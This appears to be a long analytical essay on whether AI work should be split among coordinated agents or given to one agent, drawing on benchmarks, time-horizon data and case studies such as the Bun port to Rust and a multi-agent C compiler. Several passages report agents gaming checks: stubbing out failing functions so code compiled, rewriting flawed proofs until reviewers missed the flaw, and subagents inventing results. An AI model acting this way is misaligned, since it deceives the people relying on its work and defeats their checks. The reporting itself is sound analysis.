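Making one agent responsible for the whole doesn't clearly help either. In some teams, most messages went to one agent, though nobody had planned this. On first-level tasks, this is close to the ideal arrangement, because one agent only has to collect the partial results. On third-level tasks, teams with such a leader never succeeded, while teams without one succeeded a third of the time. Liu and colleagues suspect that the leader receives more data than it can process. Larger teams may also be more likely both to produce a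 leader and to fail, so the comparison doesn't prove that leaders cause the failures. But a leader that has to gather all the data before answering must do the same calculation as a single agent, after waiting for the others' messages.

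## Does a stronger single agent remove the reason to divide the work?

A better model improves both subagents and a single integrated agent, and a laboratory can choose either, so the shrinking collaboration tax doesn't settle which arrangement is better. The largest direct comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which tested a single agent against four kinds of team on the same tasks. The first version, from December 2025, had 180 configurations, and the current one has 260. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2026 under a title that states its conclusion, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

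### One agent against four kinds of team

The teams differ in who communicates with whom. In the independent team, the agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. The centralised team has a coordinator that directs subagents over several rounds. In the decentralised team, all the agents debate each other. The hybrid team has a coordinator but also allows some direct messages between subagents.

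Kim and colleagues used nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each configuration is one model in one design on one benchmark. All designs had the same prompts, tools and limit on total iterations, so a single agent could take more steps than each member of a team. The table shows success rates averaged across the models.

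| Benchmark | Work | Single agent | Team with coordinator | Best reported team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Entry-level financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 63% (centralised) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across websites | 32% | 32% | 35% (decentralised) |
| Workbench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 63% | 62% | 66% (decentralised) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | 52% | 51% | 51% (hybrid) |
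| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34% | 28% | 35% (independent) |
| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 35% (hybrid) |

The results range from a relative gain of 81% in finance to a loss of 70% for the independent team in PlanCraft. The logs show much of the reason for this difference. To craft a stone wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to the recipe, a second to the inventory, which everyone could already see, and a third to the crafting, the only part that needed doing. In finance, a single agent searched sources one at a time and covered too few. The team assigned one agent to regulatory news, another to company filings and a third to the effects on operations, and the coordinator combined their findings.

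In the learning-rate experiment, the literature search resembles the finance tasks, because several agents can read different papers at once. Designing the experiment, writing the code and analysing the logs are more like crafting, since each step depends on the last.

These were short tasks, however, with a single agent taking about seven turns on average. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, each configuration attempted only 20 tasks, so the typical margin of error for each configuration was 20 percentage points. The small differences on those two benchmarks could easily be due to chance, but the large ones in finance and PlanCraft probably aren't.

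### The 45% boundary

Kim and colleagues also fitted a regression to all 260 results to predict when a team helps. The regression estimates how much each factor contributes to the score. It shows the benefit of adding agents shrinking as the single agent's score rises, and reaching zero at about 45%. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark fitted this rule. If the rule holds, it would weaken the reply to Drexler's critics, because each better model would push more tasks past the point where a single agent does best.

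The 45% boundary is uncertain. It comes from dividing two coefficients, 0.040 for the number of agents and 0.236 for how fast the benefit shrinks as the single agent improves. The 95% interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the data are compatible with a boundary well below or well above 45%.

Kim and colleagues call this saturation their most robust finding. But when they treat results from the same benchmark as related, the term that remains statistically significant is the single agent's score. Its effect is positive, meaning that systems do better on tasks that a single agent also does well. The claim about teams depends on a different term, the product of that score and the number of agents, which they report only as a suggestive pattern.

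Kim and colleagues also report a penalty on tasks with many tools, which they attribute to a team splitting its token budget, leaving each member too little to work with a large set of tools. But only Workbench has 16 tools, while the other benchmarks have two to seven, and on Workbench the decentralised team beat the single agent by about three points. The regression supports the penalty less clearly than its description suggests. The relevant coefficient, −0.096, applies to the number of tools multiplied by a design's efficiency, meaning its success relative to the turns it takes. Single agents have the highest efficiency, so a negative coefficient, read literally, lowers their predicted score as tools increase. Kim and colleagues themselves recommend a decentralised team for tasks with many tools.

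In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) raises a more basic objection to the 45% rule. Single-agent scores depend on the benchmark and the model family and were not randomly assigned, so a boundary between low and high scores may really be a boundary between kinds of task. The table above supports this. Single agents scored about the same on Finance-Agent and Terminal-Bench, yet adding a coordinator raised the score by 28 points on the first and lowered it by almost seven on the second. Scores also can't rise above 100%, so teams have less to gain when the single agent is already good.

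Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested for a break in comparisons collected from nine studies and found none. This is weak evidence against the rule, because only 18 of the comparisons come from Kim and colleagues, and each of those 18 used 20 tasks.

Teams might still plausibly stop helping as agents improve, because there are fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to spoil. Suppose that each round of discussion corrects 18% of the wrong answers and spoils 22% of the right ones. If the agents start at 30% accuracy, the round gains 12.6 points and loses 6.6, so accuracy rises by six points. At 60%, it gains 7.2 and loses 13.2, so accuracy falls by six points. The two effects balance at 0.18/(0.18 + 0.22), or 45%, and above that boundary discussion does harm. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives this formula but points out that one can choose the rates to match any boundary, so the match with Kim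 and colleagues isn't evidence for it. The formula does usefully predict that better checking should move the boundary. If a checker stopped nine out of ten harmful changes and let all the corrections through, discussion would help up to an accuracy of 89%.

### Comparing on an equal budget

In an equal-budget comparison, it isn't obvious which budget to make equal. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six possibilities: thinking tokens (the text a model writes for itself before it answers), total tokens, money, elapsed time, and the number of independent attempts or tool calls. Few comparisons can match all six, so the method requires researchers to declare in advance which they are matching.

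It then counts communication as helpful only if a team beats a rival that worked without communication and used at least as much of the declared resources. To show that communication doesn't help, the rival only has to do as well as the team using no more resources. A single agent that wins with fewer resources is therefore enough to show that communication doesn't help on that task, while a team's win is inconclusive if it used more resources than its rival.

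The natural rival for a team on questions with short answers is a vote. The same model answers the question several times without seeing its earlier answers, and a program picks the most common one. The number of answers that makes the comparison fair is easy to underestimate. Let *K* agents debate for *T* rounds, with each reading what the others wrote in the previous round, and let *r* be the share of a single attempt's tokens that the model writes itself. The debate then costs as much as

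*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

independent attempts. Five agents that debate for three rounds make 15 calls. In the last two rounds they also read 40 messages from each other, and if *r* is 0.2, this reading costs as much as eight more attempts. The fair rival is therefore a vote among 23 answers. Comparing the debate with one answer, or even five, would credit communication with what the extra attempts contributed.

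Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this to 516 team configurations from the nine studies. In five of the studies, researchers compared the same teams with both a single answer and a vote. Teams beat the single answer in 123 cases, but in 53 of these they did not beat the vote. Across all comparisons with a vote or a matched budget, teams scored 4.2 points lower on average and tied or trailed in 74% of them. In one study, Tran and Kiela gave both sides the same number of thinking tokens. Teams led by 7.7 points with a budget of 100 tokens, which cut off the reasoning of both sides, but on average they trailed at every budget from 500 tokens up.

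The nine studies are not a representative sample. Six are sceptical audits, and one supplies more than a third of the configurations. Another reports the best score it observed for its single-agent baselines, which favours them. The audit is good evidence that weak baselines have inflated many reported gains, but it can't show how often teams help in general.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a controlled experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. On 250 difficult multiple-choice questions, a single answer was right 41% of the time, and a debate among five copies of the model was right 57% of the time. A vote among 16 independent answers reached 58% and used about 30% fewer tokens than the debate. In a placebo version of the debate, where the agents received messages about different questions, they still scored 55%. Almost all of the debate's 16-point gain over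 a single answer therefore came from repeated attempts rather than from discussion.

A second test gave the agents different information. Each question asked which of four candidates was best on ten criteria. All five agents saw four criteria that favoured the wrong candidate, and each also saw two of the other six, which together favoured the right one. The agents that debated were right 18% of the time. A vote among 30 answers from agents with partial views used about as many tokens and was right 1% of the time, so communication did help. But random guessing would have scored 25%, and agents given the placebo messages did as well as guessing. Every agent mentioned both of its extra criteria in only 6% of cases. A single agent with all ten criteria was right 92.5% of the time and used about a thirtieth of the debate's tokens.

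Stronger models shared information much better in tests by Sun and colleagues, so the 18% figure may not tell us much about current systems. Voting is also a poor baseline for a research team, because two papers on a learning rate schedule can't be counted as the same answer. An equal-budget test of research would have to let the single agent attempt the whole project several times and then choose the best attempt, which would require a good judge.

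The asymmetric standard helps interpret the results of Kim and colleagues. Both sides had the same maximum budget, but the decentralised teams took 26 turns on average and the single agents about seven. The teams' losses in PlanCraft are therefore convincing, since the single agent did better with less computation. The teams' gains in finance may partly reflect extra computation, although stopping early with budget left is also a real weakness in a single agent.

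### Longer tasks without a handoff

None of these tests covers a project that lasts days. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete by itself. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, and record or estimate how long each takes a skilled person. They then have an agent attempt the tasks and fit a curve that relates its success rate to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the agent succeeds half the time. This length is in human time, so an agent with a four-hour horizon may need only a few minutes for a four-hour task.

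The horizons have grown very fast. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5, though a later correction to METR's method lowered recent values by up to 20%. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and horizons double roughly every four months. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, but it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It published a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol in June but does not consider it robust. The best agents can therefore handle some tasks that take a person two working days, but how far beyond that they go is unknown.

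If an agent can reliably do only an hour of human work, someone has to divide a two-day project into many pieces, however much work the handoffs add. If an agent can do 16 hours of work, the project may not need to be divided at all. But a 50% chance of success is too low for most research, and the time horizon at 80% success is shorter. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and a way to score the result, and research projects often have neither.

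Context windows have also grown. Since 2024, Google has offered models that accept a million tokens, just enough for the 64 papers in the earlier literature search example. But a model may not be able to use everything that fits in its window. The single agents that Liu and colleagues tested failed most of their largest tasks with less than a quarter of the window filled.

Rereading a long history is also expensive. Suppose an agent adds 2,000 tokens to its context at every step and reads the whole context each time. After 500 steps, its context holds a million tokens and it has read about 250 million in total. Five agents that each take 100 of those steps read about 50 million in total, a fifth as much. Caching, which lets a model reuse earlier computation on the same text, makes the rereading much cheaper, but it doesn't help the model find the right detail among a million tokens. Summarising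 the history saves tokens but loses details, as with the notes in the literature search.

### Breadth, time and independent checks

Broad search is the best-known case for dividing work, largely because of the research system that Anthropic described in June 2025. If Anthropic's average token counts apply to its evaluation, the system nearly doubled a single agent's score but used almost four times the tokens. The extra tokens may be worth using on a valuable question, but the evaluation didn't compare the two with the same number of tokens.

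Later results suggest that when a team and a single agent work under the same limit, the team keeps part of such a gain on some kinds of search and loses most of it on others. In finance, even the worst team design improved on the single agent by 57%. On BrowseComp-Plus, which is closer to ordinary web research, a team with a coordinator did almost no better than the single agent, and a decentralised team scored three points higher.

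Specialised tools can matter more than the number of agents. In a study by Jwalapuram and colleagues that *PACE* includes, automatically designed teams running on GPT-5 scored between 20% and 63% on the SMFR benchmark and cost $427 to $9,239. A team built by experts scored 96.5% for $555. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi suggests that the expert team's lead came from tools made for the subject, not from conversation between the agents. This favours Drexler's specialists, but a single agent might do as well with the same tools.

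An equal-budget comparison doesn't measure elapsed time, and saving time can justify extra computation. In the time model, a team could almost halve the duration of a large project. The tasks in Kim and colleagues' study were short, so there was little time to save. Three debating agents took 26 turns in total, or almost nine each, so even with perfect overlap they would have needed more rounds than the single agent's seven. Three independent agents took 11 turns in total, or fewer than four each, but they produced the worst results on most benchmarks. Parallel work saves time when agents can work for long stretches without communicating, and a literature search has more of those stretches than the rest of the learning-rate experiment.

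Independent checks are useful even when a single agent could do all the work. In the tests of Kim and colleagues, errors from omitting known facts affected 16 to 25% of the baseline runs but only 8% of those with a coordinator, which compared the subagents' results before combining them. But the checker has to stay independent. In the Llama experiment, the debating agents all agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five copies that never talked. A laboratory should therefore give less weight to agreement among five services after a long discussion than to agreement without one.

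### How large should an undivided part be?

Longer horizons weaken the case for dividing a project, while independent checks strengthen it, and a simple calculation shows where the two effects balance. Suppose a project contains 16 hours of work, failures occur at a constant rate, and the agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, so it finishes the whole project correctly half the time. If the project is split in half, the agent has a 71% chance of completing each half correctly and therefore a 50% chance of completing both. Dividing the project gains nothing by itself, but it helps if a checker finds each failure at the end of a part, because the agent then repeats only that part. Suppose each check takes one hour, including the handoff. The table gives the expected hours of work and checking until every part is correct.

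| 50% horizon | One part | Two parts | Four parts | Eight parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 34.0 | 25.5 | 23.8 | 26.2 |
| 32 hours | 24.0 | 21.4 | 21.8 | 25.1 |
| 128 hours | 18.5 | 18.8 | 20.4 | 24.3 |

With a horizon of 16 hours, four parts are best. At 32 hours, two parts are slightly better than four, and at 128 hours the agent should do the whole project before anyone checks it. In this model, the best length of a part grows roughly with the square root of the horizon, so an agent with four times the horizon should work about twice as long between checks. The best length shrinks if checks and handoffs take fewer resources. If AI reduces those resources as fast as it extends horizons, the best length doesn't change.

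The calculation favors division because it assumes that the checker catches every failure. In research, a flawed experiment may pass every check until someone tries to repeat it, and if the checker misses most failures, the extra handoffs are wasted. One agent could also save its work at each checkpoint and have a separate service check it, which would add an independent review without dividing the project.

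As agents get stronger, it will therefore probably make sense to divide research into larger parts, though more slowly than the time horizons suggest. With a strong model, the learning-rate experiment could sensibly use several agents for the literature search, one agent for everything from the design to the write-up, and a separate reviewer. This arrangement needs fewer handoffs than giving each of the six stages to a different service.

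This helps the services model in one respect. A service is defined by the bounds of its task, so an agent that runs one experiment on a fixed budget and returns a paper is still a service, and coordination makes up a smaller share of its cost. The tests are also consistent with Drexler's picture of an economy of specialists, since none of them shows that one agent should run both a chemical plant and a finance department.

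But the saving comes mostly from having fewer interfaces, and little of it from AI's skill at writing them. Within one project, the evidence favours giving the connected steps to a single agent, as Drexler's critics expected. As a service's task grows, more planning, interpretation and decision-making happens inside the service, and other services and people see only the final result.

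## Where do coordination costs fall in real AI-run projects?

Benchmarks score every task, and their designers usually decide how to divide the work. In a real project, someone has to divide the work and judge the result, which can take more effort than passing messages between agents. In 2026, engineers and researchers published detailed accounts of projects in which AI agents did most of the work. None of these projects gave a single agent the same job on the same budget, so we can't use the accounts to measure the overhead share, but they do show where problems arose and who had to deal with them.

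### Porting Bun to Rust

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. Bun was written in 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand, and memory mistakes had caused many crashes and leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner moved the whole program to Rust in 11 days, using about 50 automated workflows and a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

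The work divided naturally into 1,448 files. Before any agent translated one, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. Another workflow determined how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded this in a table. With these two documents, an agent translating one file could count on the others to follow the same rules. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for errors and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers worked in separate contexts, without seeing the writer's reasoning.

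The agents began interfering with each other's work about two minutes into the full run. They shared one copy of the files and used Git, software that records and merges changes to code. One agent ran a command that sets aside all unsaved changes, another brought them back, and a third command discarded them. A separate copy for every agent would have filled the disk, so Sumner banned the commands and split the agents among four copies, 16 to each. This ended the interference, but later a single slow search could still freeze the shared disk for minutes.

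At the peak, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and none of the code worked yet. The old program had been one unit, but Sumner wanted about 100 separately compiled parts, which can't have circular dependencies. Removing those dependencies revealed about 16,000 compiler errors. Critics of dividing work worry about this kind of integration, but the compiler reports where each error is, so a workflow could sort the errors and assign them to 64 agents.

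Bun's test suite then served the same purpose. Its tests are written in TypeScript and check Bun's behavior regardless of the language Bun is written in, so they worked on both the old program and the new one. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six platforms.

These checks had gaps. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, agents replaced some failing functions with empty stand-ins, which compiled. He then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. The port passed every test but still introduced 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and now failed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, a check that runs in every version of a Zig program is left out of the release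 version in Rust, along with any work done inside it.

Another regression came from a failed handoff. The original code sized certain blocks of memory at 2,048 entries. The port used 64 as a placeholder, with a comment that a later phase would supply the right value, but no later agent did. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

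The computation cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. If all 64 agents had worked without a break for the 11 days, they would have done 704 days of work, so a single agent might have needed almost two years. The main gain from dividing the work was therefore speed. Sumner spent most of those 11 days reading the agents' output and changing the workflows when something went wrong. His account is a company's report on its own model, but Willison (2026), an outside programmer, found the version number of the unreleased Bun in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that Anthropic already uses it.

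### A compiler without a coordinator

A port is unusually easy to divide, because the original program defines what each part should do. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the C programming language from scratch, with no original to translate. In two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code that can compile the Linux operating system. The computation cost just under $20,000.

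The team had no coordinator, and the agents didn't send each other messages. An agent claimed a task by writing a text file into a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git rejected the second claim and that agent chose a different task. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its copy, published its own changes and deleted the text file. Merge conflicts were frequent, but Carlini reports that the agents could resolve them. The pairs that Khatua and colleagues tested did much worse, perhaps because they couldn't see each other's code or run the tests on the merged program before submitting it.

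Running agents in parallel worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. Later, each agent worked on getting a different open-source program to compile. But compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was a single task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents made no more progress than one would have.

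Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler, as a reference. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel then worked, the bug was not in the selected files. If it failed, the test could switch some of those files back to GCC and try again. Halving the suspect files each time would find a single faulty file among 1,000, for example, in about ten rounds. Each agent started from a different selection, so the agents found different bugs and could work in parallel again.

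Some bugs appeared only when the new compiler built both files in a particular pair, though each file worked if GCC built the other. Finding these bugs took a further search over combinations of files. By Brooks's formula, 1,000 files form 499,500 pairs, which is too many for a team to test them all. With GCC as a reference, the search could at least run automatically.

Dividing the work also took effort that no test measured. Each session began with no memory of earlier ones, so agents spent much of their time reading notes to find out where the project stood. They often wrote functions that already existed, and Carlini assigned one agent to merge the duplicates. Towards the end, new features kept breaking old ones until he added automatic checks on every change. He writes that most of his own effort went into the tests and the feedback that agents received, so the human work shifted from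 writing the compiler to building ways to check it.

The compiler did well on what the tests measured but less well in other respects. The code it generates is less efficient than what GCC produces with all optimisation switched off, and Carlini rates the compiler's own code far below an expert's. Chris Lattner, who has built several widely used compilers, reviewed the project. One of his main points, according to Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), was that design and stewardship become more important when AI automates the writing of code.

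### Proofs that need a reader

No compiler can check a mathematical argument written in ordinary prose. Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician therefore relies on language models, and finally on the user, to decide whether the parts of a project are sound. Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026), in *AI co-mathematician*, describe how the system divides the work:

1. A project coordinator discusses the research question with the user, who approves a list of goals.
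2. The project coordinator opens a workstream for each goal, with a coordinator of its own.
3. The workstream coordinator calls on other agents to search the literature, write code or attempt proofs. They share files, so one workstream can use a program from another.
4. Several reviewer agents check the final report, and the workstream is complete only when all of them approve. If they don't, its coordinator can escalate the problem, and the user sees a warning.

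The system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%) on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level math problems. This was a record at the time. Its underlying language model had scored 19%, but the system had no token limit, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from dividing the work.

The review stage caused two kinds of trouble. Sometimes an agent couldn't repair a flawed argument and kept rewriting it until the reviewers no longer noticed the flaw. Other times the agents never agreed, and the reasoning got worse with each round. Sumner's agents could settle many disputes by running the compiler or the tests, but here the writer and the reviewers are all language models, and more rounds of review can make the result worse.

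The mathematician Marc Lackenby used the system on an open problem about finite groups. An agent wrote a proof, a reviewer found a gap in it, and the system marked the proof as incorrect. When Lackenby read the rejected proof, he noticed a clever strategy and realised he knew how to fill the gap. After his correction, the system wrote out a complete proof. The reviewer was right about the gap, but it took an expert to recognise that the rejected proof was nearly a solution. Lackenby thinks the system works best for users who know the field.

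Zheng and colleagues point out that such a system can write a 20-page proof attempt in minutes, while an expert may take days to check it. They suggest adding a formal prover, which lets a program check every step of a proof written in a formal language. This would do much of the expert's checking when existing formal libraries can express the result, but mathematicians would still have to decide whether a theorem is worth proving.

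### Two rejected papers

The most direct test in AI research comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave the main question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls and extra money for computing, and it could start subagents. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if for a leading conference.

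The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The researchers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and criticised poorly justified experiments and conclusions that did not follow from the evidence.

The worst decisions were about the direction of the research. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within about ten hours, after small experiments, and neither started again with a new approach. They ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Handoffs between agents were a smaller problem. The logs showed five cases in which a subagent invented or misrepresented results, and the coordinator, which had instructions to double-check the subagents, caught all five.

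The agents also received plenty of criticism. A subagent that saw only the finished paper reviewed each draft, and in about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the faults that the human authors later named, but mixed them with many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as similarly important. They mostly added caveats instead of changing the experiments. When one outside AI reviewing tool was much more favourable than the others, the agents gave its verdict too much weight. A better format for reviews might help a little, but someone still has to recognise which criticisms are fatal.

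As the histories of the agents running the projects grew, the system compressed them, and the agents increasingly ignored instructions they had acknowledged earlier, including the page limit and the minimum time for exploring ideas. This supports Drexler's view that a single agent has hidden coordination costs, because the agents failed to pass instructions to their own later steps.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the submissions, and some of the researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The researchers repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw mostly the same failures. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, whose abilities in frontier AI research Anthropic had deliberately limited.

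Agents do much better on research with a fixed measure of success. Kirgis and colleagues list several examples. In one, a project by the AI company Prime Intellect, agents beat the human baseline for speeding up the training of a small language model. Like Karpathy's agent, these agents could try a change, measure the result and keep whatever helped.

AI laboratories report larger gains from their own work. In July, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the model's 81-page system card, its official safety and capability report, doesn't mention this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites Claude's rising success rate in open-ended coding sessions, but a language model judged whether those sessions succeeded. That kind of automated judgement was too lenient in the two rejected projects,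 where the agent's own reviewer mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the human authors firmly rejected.

### Twice the work for reviewers

In software companies, AI-written code usually reaches people as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, with the help of AI. The company reached the target only in the tenth month.

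| Measure | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

Pull requests more than tripled, but the number of human reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as many to review. Reviewers handled most of the increase by approving changes without comment, while AI systems took over much of the checking.

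Quality didn't suffer on the available measures. Developers later reversed about the same share of changes, and bug fixes didn't become unusually common after AI-written changes. This gives some support to the reply to Drexler's critics, because AI seems to have taken over much of the checking. But these measures miss slower problems, such as code that nobody understands well enough to maintain, and He and colleagues don't claim to have measured those.

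The gain is also uncertain, because developers chose when and how much to use AI. The preferred estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46%, less than the doubling in the raw data. Output rose by about 44% in newer codebases but only by 12% in older ones, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. One plausible reason for the gap is that newer codebases use more modern technology, and another is that older code contains more unwritten assumptions that a change must fit.

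Public software projects show a similar shift in reviewing. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub, a site where developers share code, received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest. When people took part, they were often steering an agent rather than evaluating the code. In open-source AI research code, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no signs of AI use. The rate for AI pull requests was typically about eight points lower, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the human review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

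People can take longer to review AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code.

Review is a coordination cost only to the extent that dividing the work requires more of it, and a pull request at this company might come from a team or from a single agent. Either way, faster agents give people more to read, and human review takes up a growing share of the time because it doesn't get faster.

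The effect on finished products is smaller still. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of their AI use. Commits (saved changes to code) rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code. The total gain was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. But the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. Four large app stores had moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

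Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25, which is low. A simple calculation illustrates what this means. Suppose output *Y* depends equally on AI effort *A* and human effort *H*, which both start at 1:

*Y* = (½*A*<sup>−3</sup> + ½*H*<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>

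The exponent −3 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. If AI effort rises by 180% and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, so the similarity to the measured 30% may be a coincidence. But the calculation explains why easier coordination among agents may do little for a laboratory whose people are already the bottleneck.

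### When a test can replace judgement

Integration took little work in these projects when an automatic test could determine whether the parts fit, and a lot when someone had to judge. The difference depends on whether the project has a reference for the right answer, such as an older program, another compiler or a number to improve. Engineering and research projects don't divide neatly on this, because the quality of the C compiler's code is a matter of judgement, while a test can measure how fast a small language model trains.

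A reference also makes AI reviewers more useful. In Sumner's project, a reviewer could compare the new code with the original. One reviewer noticed that code that had compiled without errors would release the same memory twice. The reviewers of the mathematical proofs and the two research papers also found real faults, but had no reference to show whether a revision had fixed them.

In the learning-rate experiment, a simple test could compare the schedule's 100,000 steps with the run's 80,000 and stop the run because they differ. But someone has to think of the test first, which may happen only after the first mistake. After that, the test takes almost no effort to run and catches the same mistake every time. Sumner worked this way throughout, changing the workflow that had produced an error instead of correcting the code by hand.

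Tests, like Agora's protocols, are therefore most worthwhile for work that repeats. Sumner's porting guide was used for 1,448 files, and Carlini's agents ran their tests for two weeks. A laboratory that compares hundreds of learning rate schedules in the same way could justify similar effort, and AI would make the tests easier to write. Tests can do much less for a question that a laboratory asks only once, because there is no earlier answer to compare with. Someone who understands the whole experiment still has to judge whether the new schedule was compared with a fair alternative and whether a small gain on one model matters.

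## Does the coordinator become an agent in all but name?

When no test can settle whether the parts of a project fit together, somebody has to judge the project as a whole. If AI takes over that job too, as predicted in the reply to Drexler's critics, the services would still exist, but the coordinator running them may have nearly everything that makes an integrated agent.

The answer depends on what "agent" means. Drexler writes that people tacitly assume advanced AI agents exist continuously as individuals, learn from their own experience, develop by changing themselves and pursue goals in the outside world. He argues that these assumptions come from biology and that capable AI systems don't need these traits. A coordinator for the learning-rate experiment needs none of them. It could therefore become an integrated agent, which only has to run one project, without coming close to the AGI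 agent that Drexler argues against.

### Five criteria

A laboratory could examine any particular coordinator with five criteria, each of which suggests a test in the learning-rate experiment:

1. The coordinator holds the overall goal. Suppose the laboratory no longer wants to know whether the new schedule lowers the loss, but whether it saves training time. If telling the coordinator is enough to redirect the whole project, the coordinator holds the goal.
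2. It keeps the state of the project. If someone deletes its memory halfway through, the project stalls until another component reconstructs what has happened.
3. It chooses and revises the division. When the literature search finds that the schedule is an old one under another name, the coordinator cancels or replaces the remaining stages.
4. It understands the parts well enough to catch mismatches. It notices that the schedule lasts 100,000 steps and the training run only 80,000, even though nobody wrote a test for this.
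5. Its training rewarded the outcome of the whole. Developers reinforced whatever led to a good final result, not just well-written briefs or summaries.

A coordinator can meet any of these criteria to a degree. A single agent that runs the whole experiment clearly holds the goal and the state, decides the order of the work, and has a fair chance of catching mismatches because the relevant facts are in its context. Its training may or may not have rewarded complete projects. Training is on the list because Shah and Ngo expected integrated systems to win mainly through end-to-end training, so a coordinator that learns from the final result has one of the advantages they expected.

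The table applies the criteria to four arrangements.

| Criterion | Fixed pipeline | Matching service | Model directing copies of itself | Team with a shared board and no coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the goal | No, the programmers do | No, it sees one task at a time | Yes | Every member reads it, but nobody is in charge of it |
| Keeps the state | Only the stage reached | No | Yes, in its context and notes | The board does |
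| Chooses and revises the division | No, the code fixes it | It chooses the service but not the task | Yes | Members choose their own tasks |
| Catches mismatches | Only those a programmer foresaw | No | Often, if the subagents' reports contain the facts | Any member might |
| Training rewarded the whole outcome | Possible but not necessary | Only good matches | In some systems | Possible but not necessary |

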